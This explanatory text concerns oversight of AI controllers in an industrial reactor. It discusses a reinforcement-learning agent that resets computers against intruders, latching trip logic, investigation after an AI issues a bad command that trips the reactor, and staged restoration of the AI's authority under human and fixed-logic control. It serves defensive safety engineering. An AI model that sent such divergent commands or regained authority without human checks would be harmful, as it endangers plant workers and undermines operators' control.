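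Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network packets. It can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its network address and passwords. This shuts out the intruder but can interrupt the process. In training, the agent loses 2 points for resetting a computer, 3 for resetting a tank process, and 10 for every 30 seconds a tank stays corrupted. It also loses points as the intruder gets further into the computers.

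The best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the intrusion has progressed and updates them after each set of counts. Le and Stadler ran it 20 times on the emulated plant against each of three attacker strategies, with 100 decisions in each run. Its total penalty was close to that of an agent that could see all the intruder's moves, and it did better than versions that received only the raw counts. In simulation, it also beat a fixed threshold rule.

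These results may not transfer to a real plant. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses using a model that includes the attacker's behaviour. A real attacker may behave differently. Le and Stadler also had to simplify the relationship between traffic and the state of the network. They collected 40,000 measurements in 14 days, but estimating the full relationship would have required about 100 million, which would have taken 95 years at the same pace.

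Le and Stadler leave operational safety for future work and plan to include safety constraints in tests with an industrial partner. With the penalties they set, the benefit of resetting a tank process exceeds the penalty for the reset within 30 seconds if the chance of corruption is above 30 percent. An agent that reset the process at that threshold would be resetting a healthy one up to 70 percent of the time. The penalties are also the same whether a tank is half empty or about to overflow.

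In the reactor, resetting the PLC that controls the coolant could cause a loss of cooling. The agent should only be able to request a reset, and fixed logic should allow the reset only when the reactor is already in its safe state.

### Resetting and restarting the reactor

After a trip, the reactor should stay in its safe state even if the temperature returns to normal. Engineers call this latching:

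tripped now = trip signal OR (tripped before AND NOT reset)

Pressing the reset button has no effect while the trip signal is present. The logic should respond only at the moment the button is pressed, because otherwise a jammed button would stop the latch from holding the next trip.

The reset button should be next to the equipment, where the person pressing it can see a leak or somebody inside the robot cell. Resetting should only release the latch, and starting the equipment should take a separate command, so that a reset doesn't immediately return control to the AI.

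The equipment also needs monitoring while it is shut down. In 2002, First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi left 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical in a distillation column that it had shut down and thought was isolated. Steam leaked through closed valves and heated the chemical, and the column exploded five weeks after the shutdown. The CSB advises plants to keep monitoring temperature and pressure in equipment on standby.

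Before anyone resets the reactor, engineers need to find out why it tripped and whether every part of the trip worked. At Salem, workers restarted a nuclear reactor without realising that its automatic shutdown had failed. The investigation should follow the same steps each time, because after many false alerts staff may assume that the latest one is false too.

The first step is to preserve the evidence. For the reactor, it includes:

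- the exact version of the AI model, its settings and its recent training data
- the inputs the AI received and the commands it sent, with times
- the independent temperature readings and the monitor's calculations
- the valve positions, alarms, bypasses and operators' actions

CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. The plant should also stop automatic retraining at once, because the next update could overwrite the model that caused the trip. If an intrusion is possible, specialists should copy the computers' memory before anyone reboots them.

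Engineers can then run the saved model on the saved inputs. If it produces the same bad command, they can study the fault safely on a test computer. If it doesn't, the cause may be tampering, a hardware fault, a timing problem or an input that wasn't logged.

The physical restart should be under conventional control. A trip at 88 °C leaves the vessel full of unreacted material, which the coolant then chills. With the feed still shut and the stirrer running, operators should take a sample and slowly warm the vessel to make the material react. They can start the feed once the remaining material could warm the contents by less than 40 °C, because the vessel then can't get from 80 °C to 120 °C even without cooling.

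The CSB recommends a full safety review before restarting after an emergency shutdown, a written restart procedure, and checklists and diagrams for valve positions. Restarting with a new control system requires the same precautions. In 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in West Virginia after replacing its control system. The company hadn't tested and calibrated the equipment or trained the operators adequately, and a runaway reaction killed two people.

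### Restoring the AI's authority

CISA and its partners advise testing AI first on separate infrastructure, then on realistic equipment outside production, and then in the plant. The reactor's repaired model should first run on the saved inputs from the incident, and on variations such as a hotter feed or a slower valve. It can then run beside the conventional controller on live readings, with no connection to the valves.

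A trial without failures is weak evidence by itself that a repair worked. If the old model failed once every two years on average and the repair did nothing, the model would still have a 96 percent chance of getting through a month without a failure. The trial should therefore cover particular conditions, including the one that caused the trip, as well as a minimum number of days. If the fault appeared on a cold night with a new supplier's feed, a warm month with the old feed is little evidence that the repair worked.

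Running the AI without authority also doesn't show how it handles the results of its own commands, because the conventional controller keeps the vessel near 80 °C. Engineers can partly make up for this by running the AI in a simulator, where its commands do change the temperature.

The AI should regain its authority only after engineers have reproduced the fault and explained its cause, the repaired model has passed those tests, and the monitor, fallback controller and trip have passed a fresh test. Its authority should then grow in steps. At first, it might move the coolant valve no more than 5 percentage points from the conventional controller's setting, and only when experienced operators are present. Another unexplained alert would end the trial and return the reactor to conventional control.

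If nobody can find the cause, leaving the AI disconnected is safer, even if conventional control costs more. Someone who isn't responsible for that month's production should make the decision, because the extra energy cost is visible every day, unlike the risk of another divergence.
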